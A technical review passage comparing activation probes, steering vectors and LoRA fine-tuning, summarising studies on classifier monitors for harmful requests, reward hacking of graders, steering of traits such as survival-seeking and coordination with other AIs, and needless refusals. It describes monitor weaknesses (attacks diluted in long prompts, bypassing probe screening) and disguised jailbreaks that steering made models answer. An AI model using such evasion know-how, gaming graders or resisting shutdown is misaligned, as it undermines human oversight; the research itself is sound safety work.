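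Chai and colleagues also tested their method against reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting a grader's biases. In one test, GPT-4o-mini made wrong answers longer without correcting them. The unmodified Qwen model picked the right answer only 1.4% of the time, and averages from 80 examples raised this to 78.4%. But the wrong answer was also the longer one in those 80 examples, so a grader that had only learned to prefer short answers would also score well. Unlike the length test in GENIES, this test didn't reverse the relationship between length and correctness from source to target. It also has no LoRA result for comparison.

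### From easy science questions to other tests

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers based on Llama-3.1-8B to recognise correct answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested them on other benchmarks. The table compares the accuracy of a linear probe on the model's middle layer with that of rank-16 LoRA.

| Test | Probe | LoRA |
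|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (new questions from the source) | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 75.6% | 61.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 81.0% | 52.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 71.1% | 75.9% |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 69.6% | 83.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 58.8% | 80.0% |

On the five unfamiliar tests, the probe averaged 71.2% and LoRA 70.7%, but their scores differed widely on individual tests. The probe did better on science questions, including the harder ones, and LoRA did better when the form of the task changed. The result on harder questions is more relevant to oversight, where people may be able to label only easy cases. The difference-of-means probes of Mallen and colleagues had also generalized well from easy questions to hard ones, despite doing relatively poorly on familiar data.

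LoRA may have won without learning a more general notion of correctness. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that training on science questions left the abilities needed for BoolQ untouched, so the model used the ones it already had. With a few worked examples in its prompt, the original model scored 83.8% on BoolQ, 76.8% on HellaSwag and 83.1% on StoryCloze. These scores are all close to LoRA's, which fits this explanation.

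On the two unfamiliar science tests, LoRA did worse than the original model with prompting, which scored 65.3% on ARC-Challenge and 67.0% on OpenBookQA. The prompted model saw all the answer options together, which gave it an advantage. Even so, it's odd that training on easy science questions would make a model worse at hard ones. Fine-tuning may have damaged useful features, or the training settings may have been poor.

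### Detecting high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, on detecting conversations in which a bad response could cause serious harm, such as those about medical treatment. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, about 8,000 in all. The six test datasets were quite different, and included doctors' notes, mental health posts and conversations in which a model uses software tools. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and people who checked samples mostly agreed with its labels.

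The main probe takes activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. It has two trained vectors. One, q, determines how much each token counts, and the other, v, scores the token:

score = Σ aᵢ(v·hᵢ), where aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σ exp(q·hⱼ)

This attention probe scored a random high-stakes conversation higher than a random low-stakes one 91.6% of the time, averaged over the six datasets. McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of several smaller models on the same examples. Llama-3.1-8B did better than the probe, while Gemma-3-12B and two models with about a billion weights each did worse.

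These rankings partly reflect model size, because the probe used activations from a model with 70 billion weights. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored only 88.7%, at least three points below a fine-tuned version of the same model. Comparing the two methods on the same model is the better way to test whether frozen or fine-tuned features carry over better, though a developer who already runs the larger model will find the comparison with its probe more useful.

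Gemma's poor result may come from its training settings. McKenzie and colleagues tried updating its weights after every 4 batches of examples instead of every 128. This raised its score on the tool-use data from below 70% to about 90%, a much larger difference than that between the probe and most of the classifiers it was compared with. They acknowledge that a more thorough search of training settings might change the rankings.

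They used development examples from four of the six test datasets to make some of these choices, so only two datasets were completely new. On one, a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the probe outperformed every other monitor except a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. On the other, the mental health posts, it performed worse than all the other monitors. It is unclear why.

Some of the probe's mistakes seem to come from relying on keywords. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". A classifier that only counted words was right 88.9% of the time on the training data, so the probe could have learned to rely on keywords there. But a similar word-based classifier did far worse than the probe on the new datasets, so the probe must have learned more than keywords.

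The probe also improved with only 32 labelled examples from the target datasets. So few examples would barely change a difference of means, but you can continue training a probe on the new examples alone. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned models the same examples, so we don't know which method would have improved more.

### Retraining one layer or many

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) varied how much of a model they retrained to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the roughly 70,000 training prompts, half of which were harmful. The harmful test prompts included questions disguised in ways that didn't occur in training, and 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to get harmful answers. The researchers measured performance at false-alarm rates between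 0.1% and 10%, because a filter that blocks many harmless requests is of little use.

The best linear probes on the large Claude model did better than a separate fine-tuned classifier costing 2% as much to run as that model, but worse than one costing 9% as much. Retraining only the large model's last layer matched a separate classifier costing 25% as much, and retraining the whole model did slightly better.

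One of the probes has a similar setup to the model with a single retrained layer. For both, the researchers ended the prompt with a question asking whether the prompt was harmful, and took the answer from that point. The probe, which was trained with every layer of the model frozen, did worse than the retrained model. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one made no clear difference.

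This is evidence against two general explanations of why probes might carry over better. If extra trainable weights led to overfitting, or if changing more layers damaged useful features, performance on unfamiliar prompts should have fallen as Cunningham and colleagues retrained more of the model. But these problems may not matter much with 70,000 varied examples. GENIES used only 650, which leaves many more accidental patterns for a flexible method to fit.

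The best learning rate depended strongly on the number of layers being trained, so Cunningham and colleagues lowered it proportionally as they retrained more layers. Using one rate throughout could have made full fine-tuning look worse than it is.

### Finding a short attack in a long prompt

A probe can also fail because of how it combines the scores of individual tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 10, and someone hides it in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score 0. By itself the request averages 10, but in the long prompt the average is

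(50 × 10) / 900,050 ≈ 0.0006

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported this failure in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts had close to a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the cyberattack requests in long prompts.

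The same kind of probe missed only 1.7% when its score was the highest value of a moving average instead of a plain average. The direction still worked on long prompts, and the plain averaging had caused the problem. But the new rule also flagged 14% of harmless long prompts, up from 0.5% with the plain average, and 75% of harmless conversations about security, up from 8%.

A more elaborate probe computes a weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training an older kind of attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well, but training then took 22 times the resources.

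Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with Gemini models that they prompted, but didn't fine-tune, to detect attacks, so the results don't show how probes compare with fine-tuning. On an error measure that weighs false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.0% and the elaborate probe 2.6%. The difference was much larger on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, where the probe missed 42% and Gemini Flash missed 21%.

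### What a probe saves

Developers may accept somewhat lower accuracy from a probe because it takes so little computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention probe needs about 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate Llama-3.1-8B classifier needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many.

The estimate is for the case where Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the user, so getting its activations takes no extra computation. To check text written by another model, we would first have to run Llama-3.3-70B on it, which takes about 140 billion operations per token, almost nine times as many as the separate classifier. A LoRA classifier needs a second pass even when it uses the same model as the one answering the user, because LoRA changes the activations in every layer from the first one it adapts. Retraining only the last layer is a compromise,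 since the computation for all the earlier layers can be shared.

A probe doesn't have to replace the more accurate classifier. It can check every conversation and pass on only the doubtful ones, at a cost of

cost of the probe + f × cost of the second classifier

where f is the share it passes on. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. McKenzie and colleagues matched the accuracy of their fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B while using it on only 40% of conversations. Combining the methods can even improve accuracy, because they make different mistakes.

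Anthropic has built such a system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that probes were about as robust as small fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of attacks, and that combining the two could be more robust than either alone. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, its earlier classifiers required 23.7% more computation, while the new system adds about 1%. The whole system accounts for this reduction, not just the probe. Screening prompts with a probe first also gives attackers a new target, because a prompt that gets past the probe never reaches the stronger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues had not tested their probes against people deliberately trying to fool them.

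Tsatsos (2026) found in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that replacing the main model often doesn't require training a new probe. He trained probes on four base models to recognise unsafe requests, then used them unchanged on chat and reasoning models derived from those models. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Even at 35 degrees the cosine is 0.82, so most of the difference between the two groups still lies along the old direction. The share of pairs in which the unsafe request scored higher never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points, and sometimes it rose.

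### Why a probe sometimes wins

When a probe beats a fine-tuned model on new data, the reason may be that the probe has fewer parameters for fitting chance patterns in the source data. Fine-tuning may also have distorted features that the probe leaves frozen, or the fine-tuned model may have been a weak baseline.

Some evidence suggests that fewer parameters help when data are scarce. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, a probe with one trained vector did best on small training sets, and the attention probe, with two, needed more data to overtake it. But the number of parameters doesn't explain LoRA's poor results on science questions. Damirchi and colleagues also trained a network on how the frozen model's activations change from layer to layer. It had 4.76 million parameters, more than LoRA trains in the rank-8 example from the first section, yet it scored 73.8% on ARC-Challenge and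 77.2% on OpenBookQA, well above LoRA on both.

This could mean that frozen features help, or that LoRA had poor training settings. Cunningham and colleagues' results are evidence against a general benefit from freezing, since retraining a layer improved on the best probes. The evidence for weak baselines is strongest for Gemma-3-12B, where a single training setting made a large difference, and for the LoRA grader, which was trained on 130 examples for three passes.

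One experiment could separate these explanations. It would use one model, one set of labelled source examples and several target datasets:

1. Train a linear classifier on frozen activations at a chosen layer and token.
2. Fine-tune the layers up to that point with LoRA, together with the same kind of linear classifier at the same layer and token. Try several ranks, learning rates and stopping points, and search the probe's settings just as thoroughly.
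3. Train a classifier with as many parameters as the LoRA on the frozen activations.
4. Freeze the fine-tuned model and train a new linear classifier on its activations, using the source examples again.

If the frozen probe gets 75% on the target data and LoRA with its usual settings gets 60%, there are several possible explanations. If a better learning rate or earlier stopping brings LoRA up to 74%, it was poorly tuned in the first comparison. If LoRA stays at 60% and the large classifier on frozen activations also falls to 60%, the number of parameters is the likely cause. If LoRA stays at 60% but the large classifier stays near 75%, the changed features are more likely to be responsible. The new classifier in step 4 tests that explanation further. If it reaches 75%, the fine-tuned activations still contain a usable direction, and the problem was the original classifier trained alongside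 LoRA.

The stopping point is hard to choose because the model with the lowest error on held-out source examples may not do best on unfamiliar data. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, models with only a few retrained layers fitted the source data worse than fully trained models but did equally well on unfamiliar prompts. Using target labels to choose the stopping point would let the test data influence the model being tested. Kramár and colleagues partly avoided these problems by choosing settings on a third kind of data, different from both the training and the test data. The experiment would also need several training runs, because the fine-tuned models in McKenzie and colleagues' study varied a lot from one run to the next.

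Adding a difference of means on the same frozen activations as the linear classifier would also show whether averaging itself helps with unfamiliar data.

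## Does adding a direction change a model's behaviour as well as fine-tuning does?

Adding a difference-of-means vector usually changes a model's behaviour less than fine-tuning does. On the AxBench benchmark, difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, but its steering score was well under half of LoRA's. Later work found that a trained vector with the same number of parameters can match LoRA, so the vector's small number of parameters doesn't explain the gap. When the test prompts differ more from the training examples, the results are mixed and depend partly on how strongly researchers apply each method.

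### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench (January 2025) uses two of Google's models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Many are narrow, such as error messages about file operations.

The detection test measures AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Some of the texts without the concept are hard cases that use a related word in a different sense, such as "bank" in a text about a river when the concept is finance.

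In the steering test, the model answers ten new instructions for each concept. GPT-4o-mini rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept appears, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether it reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A fluent answer that follows the instruction but includes the concept only weakly gets 3/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. An answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the question gets zero, because a zero on any one rating makes the whole score zero.

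Wu and colleagues used half of these instructions to choose each steering method's strength, based on the overall score. This partly accounts for side effects, because a strength that ruins the answers scores badly. But side effects can still differ between methods, and the score doesn't measure damage outside those answers. LoRA and prompting had no strength to adjust, so only the steering methods could benefit from this search.

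### Good at detecting, poor at steering

The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and layer. LoReFT is a kind of fine-tuning that learns a small, input-dependent correction to the activations instead of the weights.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
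| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Rank-1 representation fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

If every answer scored either 0 or 1.5, these averages would correspond to success rates of about 16% for the difference of means, 41% for LoRA and 60% for prompting. Rank-1 representation fine-tuning, which trains one vector both to read and to steer, scored almost as high as LoRA.

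The difference of means has the highest detection score, but the linear probe and rank-1 representation fine-tuning don't score significantly lower. AxBench didn't run the detection test on any fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show that a difference of means detects concepts better than LoRA would. The test is also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

The directions did pick up more than vocabulary. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with the concept in only about 1% of the texts, and measured F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses. In one layer of the smaller model, the word counter's F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.53, while the F1 for the difference of means fell only from 0.92 to 0.71.

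The steering test is only mildly out-of-distribution. The training instructions came from Dolly, a general collection, and from sets of Python exercises and school maths problems. The test instructions came from AlpacaEval, another general collection. The training examples for a concept about code could therefore all be about code, while a test instruction might be a request for travel tips. But the task was still to work the concept into an answer, and, unlike the length test in GENIES, the steering test didn't reverse a shortcut that had worked in training.

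GPT-4o-mini also wrote the training responses that LoRA learned to imitate. A judge may give higher scores to its own way of bringing up a concept, which would favour fine-tuning, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 0.239 and 0.615.

### Training the vector

The trained vector's score of 0.026 makes a constant vector look hopeless as an alternative to LoRA. Four months later, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, got very different results with one. They introduced a new training objective, reference-free preference steering or RePS, which needs two responses to each instruction x. One response, y_c, contains the concept, and the other, y, is an ordinary answer. With the vector added to the activations, they compute

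Δ = (β/|y_c|) log P(y_c | x) − (1/|y|) log P(y | x)

and minimise −log σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function and |y| is the number of tokens in y. This makes the response with the concept more probable relative to the ordinary one. The weight β is at least 1, and it grows when the original model finds the response with the concept much less likely than the ordinary answer. A second term covers the opposite case. It removes the activations' positive component along the vector and rewards the model for preferring the ordinary answer. The same vector therefore learns to produce the concept when added and to prevent it when removed.

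The next table compares RePS with ordinary training, which only makes the example responses more probable. The Gemma-2 column averages the same four settings as before. The Gemma-3 tests used fewer concepts and allowed longer answers, so their scores can't be compared with the Gemma-2 scores.

| Method | Gemma-2 (2B and 9B) | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
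| Trained vector, ordinary training | 0.650 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Trained vector, RePS | 0.720 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, ordinary training | 0.640 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.714 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

A constant vector did about as well as LoRA on Gemma-2 and clearly better on the larger models, but LoRA did better on the smallest model. Wu, Yu and colleagues searched the same number of settings for each method, but they acknowledge that a more thorough search might improve LoRA. LoReFT barely worked on the 27-billion-parameter model, which also suggests that some of the fine-tuning baselines had poor settings.

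RePS accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Even with ordinary training, the vector's score rose from 0.026 in the first study to 0.650 in the second. One important change was that Wu, Yu and colleagues varied the vector's strength at random during training, which they say made training much more stable. A method's benchmark score can evidently depend more on such details than on the kind of method it is.

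The comparison also helps explain why the difference of means scored poorly. Both it and the trained version add one constant vector, so the gap between 0.239 and 0.650 must come mainly from which vector they add. Subtracting averages finds what distinguishes finished texts that contain the concept, while training finds what makes the later layers write such texts. Belrose's guarantee for the difference of means covers only the sign of the effect, so the effect can have the right sign but be too weak to make a model mention, for example, apple trees in an answer about tax.

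In one test, the trained vectors also worked better than prompting on unfamiliar prompts. The goal was to stop a model from following certain rules about its answers while the user told it to ignore its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. On Gemma-3-27B, suppression with a RePS vector scored 0.734 out of 2, compared with 0.275 for a written instruction placed before the user's message. Prompting worked better in a separate test with ordinary concepts, where nobody tried to override the instruction. Neither suppression test included LoRA.

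### Choosing better features

Sparse autoencoders also did better in later work. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that AxBench had relied on poor feature descriptions. They replaced these with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature of Gemma-2-9B that was active mostly on posts about baseball would be labelled "baseball". They kept only the best matches and dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the output.

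On several of the 11 sites, the average steering score was close to LoRA's AxBench score of about 0.6 for this model, though prompting still did better. These scores are good evidence that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders, but weaker evidence that they match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run LoRA on their new concepts, and they tested only concepts that some feature already matched well. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench-style descriptions, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

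They chose the strength separately for each feature, again to maximise the overall score, but with 20 instructions instead of AxBench's ten. They also found that the judge gave some answers a zero for the concept even though they were plainly about the right topic. They describe steering, even with better features, as "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is more useful for research than for products.

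*From Input to Output* (2026) reports a smaller gain on AxBench's own concepts. Its method describes both the text that activates a feature and the feature's effect on the output, then uses a language model to judge which features will steer well. Without selection, the features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.140. Selection raised a summary score, calculated across different numbers of retained features, by 23%. An improvement of that size still leaves the features far below LoRA's 0.641 in the same layer.

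### Letting the strength depend on the text

A constant vector pushes every token equally, whether or not the token needs it. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction fixed but make its strength depend on the activation:

h′ = h + (c·h + c₀)d

They extract the direction d from labelled prompts, usually 200, then train c and c₀ on ten example responses. The formula has almost the same form as a rank-1 LoRA, whose correction is (a·x)b. The main difference is that LoRA learns both a and b, whereas here the equivalent of b comes from a probe.

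On 11 tasks, such as translating, writing C++ and reasoning step by step, this method matched or beat LoRA and a form of representation fine-tuning in four models. LoRA trained on the same ten responses but couldn't use the labelled prompts, so the result favours steering when labels are easy to get and good responses are scarce. The test prompts were new but came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the results don't show how well steering or fine-tuning works on prompts from other sources.

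Hsu and colleagues chose the strength of ordinary steering based on how well the model did the task. They trained the variable strength to make the example responses more probable. Neither procedure equalised side effects, although the researchers separately measured how much steering towards one task interfered with the others.

On several tasks, even a random direction could steer the model if its strength was trained. Random directions generally did worse than extracted ones, but since they can steer at all, good steering is poor evidence that a direction represents the concept. The directions learned by LoRA and representation fine-tuning were also barely better than random ones at detecting the concepts. On AxBench, by contrast, a trained vector that steered very badly detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.912.

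### Why the best probe need not steer best

In AxBench, the linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts almost equally well, but the probe's steering score was less than half that of the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern when they compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. Detection worked best with a substantial correction for the spread of the activations, while steering worked best with directions closer to the plain difference of means.

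They also tested the explanation that only the part of an added vector lying along the difference of means changes the behaviour. This correctly predicted where along the range steering would work best for both concepts in all three models. A vector at 70 degrees to the difference of means has only about a third of its length along it. The rest disturbs the model's activations without contributing to the intended change, but it helps when reading the concept from activations because it cancels unrelated variation.

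Their comparison is stricter than AxBench's because they held the side effects on neutral text equal. They measured these from the model's probabilities for the next token without steering, P₀, and with it, P₁:

K = Σ P₀(token) log(P₀(token) / P₁(token))

If steering changes two equally likely tokens to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for instance, K is about 0.02.

Which method looks better can depend on what we hold equal. Suppose adding a direction improves the target behaviour by 10 points when it lowers general accuracy by 1 point, and by 30 points when it lowers accuracy by 10, while LoRA improves the behaviour by 20 points and lowers accuracy by 2. The direction has the largest effect, but LoRA is probably better if we allow each method to lower accuracy by only 2 points. Matching K doesn't completely solve this problem, since two methods can disturb neutral sentences equally and still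 do different amounts of damage elsewhere.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another. Using only neutral text, they fitted a linear map M from the activations of model A to those of model B, and another map R from B to A. A steering vector v from A then becomes Mv in B, while a reading vector w becomes Rᵀw, which follows from the difference Yao and colleagues describe between the two kinds of vector. The transferred reading directions kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The transferred differences of means kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the corresponding reading direction in 11 of 12 cases. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss.

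In another experiment, the researchers steered models towards answering "I don't know" to questions about obscure facts. They grouped the wrong answers by how often the model repeated them in five further attempts. For the less consistent errors, steering raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. For errors that the model kept repeating, the rate rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points. A random direction with the same side effect also changed inconsistent answers more than consistent ones, but its effect was much smaller than that of the difference-of-means direction. Steering may therefore work mainly where the model is already close to changing its answer.

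### From multiple-choice questions to free text

None of these experiments compares steering with fine-tuning when the test prompts differ greatly from the training prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) does. Rimsky and colleagues computed differences in mean activations from two-option questions about seven behaviours, and also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat to pick the letter of the matching answer. They then asked open-ended questions, and GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, on a scale up to 10.

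The table shows the results of trying to increase each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Neither method | Steering | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Accepting correction | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Making things up | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Wanting to survive | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
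| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusing requests | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

Rimsky and colleagues suggest that steering may generalise better out-of-distribution than fine-tuning. Their evidence is that training the model to choose sycophantic options made its written answers less sycophantic, while steering had the intended effect. But fine-tuning had the larger effect on five of the seven behaviours, and when the aim was to reduce the behaviours, it produced lower scores than steering on four of the seven. The sycophancy scores being compared were also only 0.00 and 1.26 on a ten-point scale, so neither method made the model very sycophantic.

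The evidence that the two methods can work together is better. Adding the vector to a fine-tuned model strengthened the effect for three of the seven behaviours, both when increasing and when reducing them. One possible reason is that fine-tuning learns little from a question the model already gets right. If p is the probability of the correct letter, the gradient of log p with respect to that letter's score is

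1 − p

At p = 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01, so the example has almost no further influence on fine-tuning. The difference of means weights every pair equally, however confident the model is, so it may use information that fine-tuning no longer picks up. Nobody tested this explanation by reweighting the fine-tuning examples.

The fine-tuning baseline was not strong. Rimsky and colleagues used one pass over the data and didn't tune the learning rate or the loss, although the fine-tuned model still picked the intended letter more than 90% of the time for most behaviours. More importantly, someone who wants to change a chatbot's written answers would normally fine-tune it on written answers. The baseline was instead trained on single letters, which tests generalisation but shows less about what fine-tuning can achieve.

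The experiment didn't compare the methods at equal strength of effect or equal side effects. All the steering vectors had the same length, and Rimsky and colleagues used multipliers of 1 and −1 after finding that larger ones made the text worse. In a separate test on Llama 2 13B, they measured the average probability of the correct answer to general knowledge questions with two options. The average was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Guessing would give 0.50, so in the worst case steering removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing, though they consider the effect small. They didn't report the same measurement for the fine-tuned models.

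The scores are also averages over 50 prompts, which can hide individual prompts where steering has little effect or the opposite effect.

### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

Fierro and Roger proposed a method that combines fine-tuning with the subtraction behind a difference of means. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show the opposite, then subtract their weights:

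w = θ⁺ − θ⁻

Contrastive weight steering steers the model towards the trait by adding a multiple of w to its original weights. To see why the subtraction might help, suppose that fine-tuning towards the trait changes the weights by s + t and fine-tuning away from it changes them by s − t. Here t is the trait and s is everything the two training runs have in common, such as the style of the responses. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps both parts, but subtracting the second change from the first cancels s and leaves 2t.

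They instructed a model to show the trait or its opposite when answering simple questions, then trained on its responses with those instructions removed. They compared weight steering with fine-tuning on the positive responses alone, and with activation steering along persona vectors, which are directions for character traits.

Activation steering was surprisingly weak on sycophancy tests that were further from the training data than those in earlier work, and weight steering worked better. The difference was clearest when the model had to change the content of its answer, not just its tone. The results were similar in an experiment on finding greatest common divisors, where the user's suggested answer was always right in the training data and always wrong in the test. This confound reverses completely between training and test, as in the GENIES length test.

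Another test used harmful requests worded like school maths problems. The goal was to make a model that had learned to answer every maths problem refuse these, using only examples of refusals to blatantly harmful requests. Weight steering worked, but activation steering with the same refusal data did not. Mixing the refusals into the fine-tuning data also generalised surprisingly well, so some of the benefit may come from changing the weights rather than from the subtraction.

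These results are evidence against the idea that adding an activation direction generalises better than training, but Fierro and Roger tested only one kind of activation steering in their main comparison. They measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, so we don't know which method would do better if both did the same amount of damage in ordinary use. They also did little to optimise weight steering, which might do better with more varied training data.

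### Reducing needless refusals

Side effects matter most when the behaviour we want to change is close to one we want to keep. For example, chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested whether steering could reduce these refusals without making models answer harmful requests. AxBench can't detect this kind of side effect because it measures only whether a concept appears in an otherwise good answer.

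They computed directions from 256 examples, including examples of the model correctly refusing harmful requests. They then chose the layer and strength that gave the largest gap between the share of harmless requests the model answered and the share of harmful ones it answered. The strength was therefore a compromise between the intended effect, refusing harmful requests, and one side effect, refusing harmless ones.

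The table shows the difference of means before and after steering. The first two columns of results give the share of harmless requests answered. The last two give a safety score, which is 1 minus a harm score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful content.

| Model | Harmless, familiar | Harmless, new dataset | Harmful, plain | Harmful, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
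| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.64 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.35 → 0.54 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The intended effect carried over well to the new dataset, and the models still refused most plainly harmful requests. But they became much less safe against harmful requests disguised to get past their safeguards. Goyal and Daumé found that the activations for disguised requests lie close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests has a similar effect on disguised ones. This side effect appeared only with disguised requests, so choosing the vector's strength on plain ones couldn't reveal it.

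One of the other methods tries to separate the two kinds of refusal directly. If v is the direction for needless refusals and u, scaled to length one, is the direction for justified ones, it computes

v′ = v − (u·v)u

and removes v′ from the activations. The result is at right angles to u, so removing it should leave justified refusals alone. Safety on disguised requests fell less than with the difference of means in all four models, but it still fell, by 0.09 to 0.25.

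The difference of means was not consistently better than the linear probe here. It increased answers to harmless requests more than the probe did in two of the models, but the probe did at least as well in the other two. The large gap between them in AxBench may therefore be specific to inserting topics into text.

The study has no LoRA baseline, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have been safer. A fair test would train LoRA on the same 256 examples, adjust both methods until the models answered the same number of harmless requests, and then compare the models' safety on disguised requests.

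## Does fine-tuning itself mostly add a constant direction?

Much of the improvement from fine-tuning a language model on a single task often comes from adding nearly the same vector to the activations for every input. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) matched LoRA's accuracy on 17 tasks with constant vectors trained by gradient descent. Vectors computed as a difference of means usually don't work as well. The gap between LoRA and steering may therefore depend less on LoRA's flexibility than on how each method finds its vector.

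### Splitting the change in two

LoRA multiplies the input by a correction matrix, so what it adds depends on the input. Write ΔW for that matrix, z for the activation that enters it, and μ for the average of z over many inputs. Then

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. The second varies from input to input and averages to zero.

Suppose ΔW multiplies the first entry of an activation by 0.4 and the second by 0.5, and there are two inputs, (10, 2) and (10, −2). Their average is μ = (10, 0).

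| Input z | LoRA adds ΔWz | Shared part ΔWμ | Varying part ΔW(z − μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (10, −2) | (4, −1) | (4, 0) | (0, −1) |

The shared part accounts for 16 of the 17 units of squared length, or 94%, and each added vector has a cosine of 0.97 with it. However, its size is a poor guide to its importance, because the shared part has no effect if the later layers respond only to the second entry.

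The shared part is large here mainly because both inputs lie far from zero in the same direction. Real activations have a similar offset. Gröger and colleagues measured the cosine between the change in activations for each input and the average change. On the 17 tasks, it was 0.91 for trained LoRAs and 0.84 for LoRAs with random weights, so most of the similarity would be there without any training.

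### Running the model with one part missing

A better test is to run the fine-tuned model with only one of the two parts. Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRAs on 18 models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and on 26 benchmarks. Seventeen of these are tasks with labelled answers, such as sorting news articles by topic or answering graduate exam questions. The other nine are behaviours:

- four traits, which are answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic, or in bullet points
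- three transformations, such as copying the input or returning its last word
- two arbitrary maps, a letter cipher and a table that assigns an unrelated word to each first letter.

They estimated μ at the last token of held-out prompts. They then either replaced what LoRA adds with ΔWμ, at every token and every adapted matrix, or subtracted ΔWμ from it. The table gives the share of LoRA's improvement that remained.

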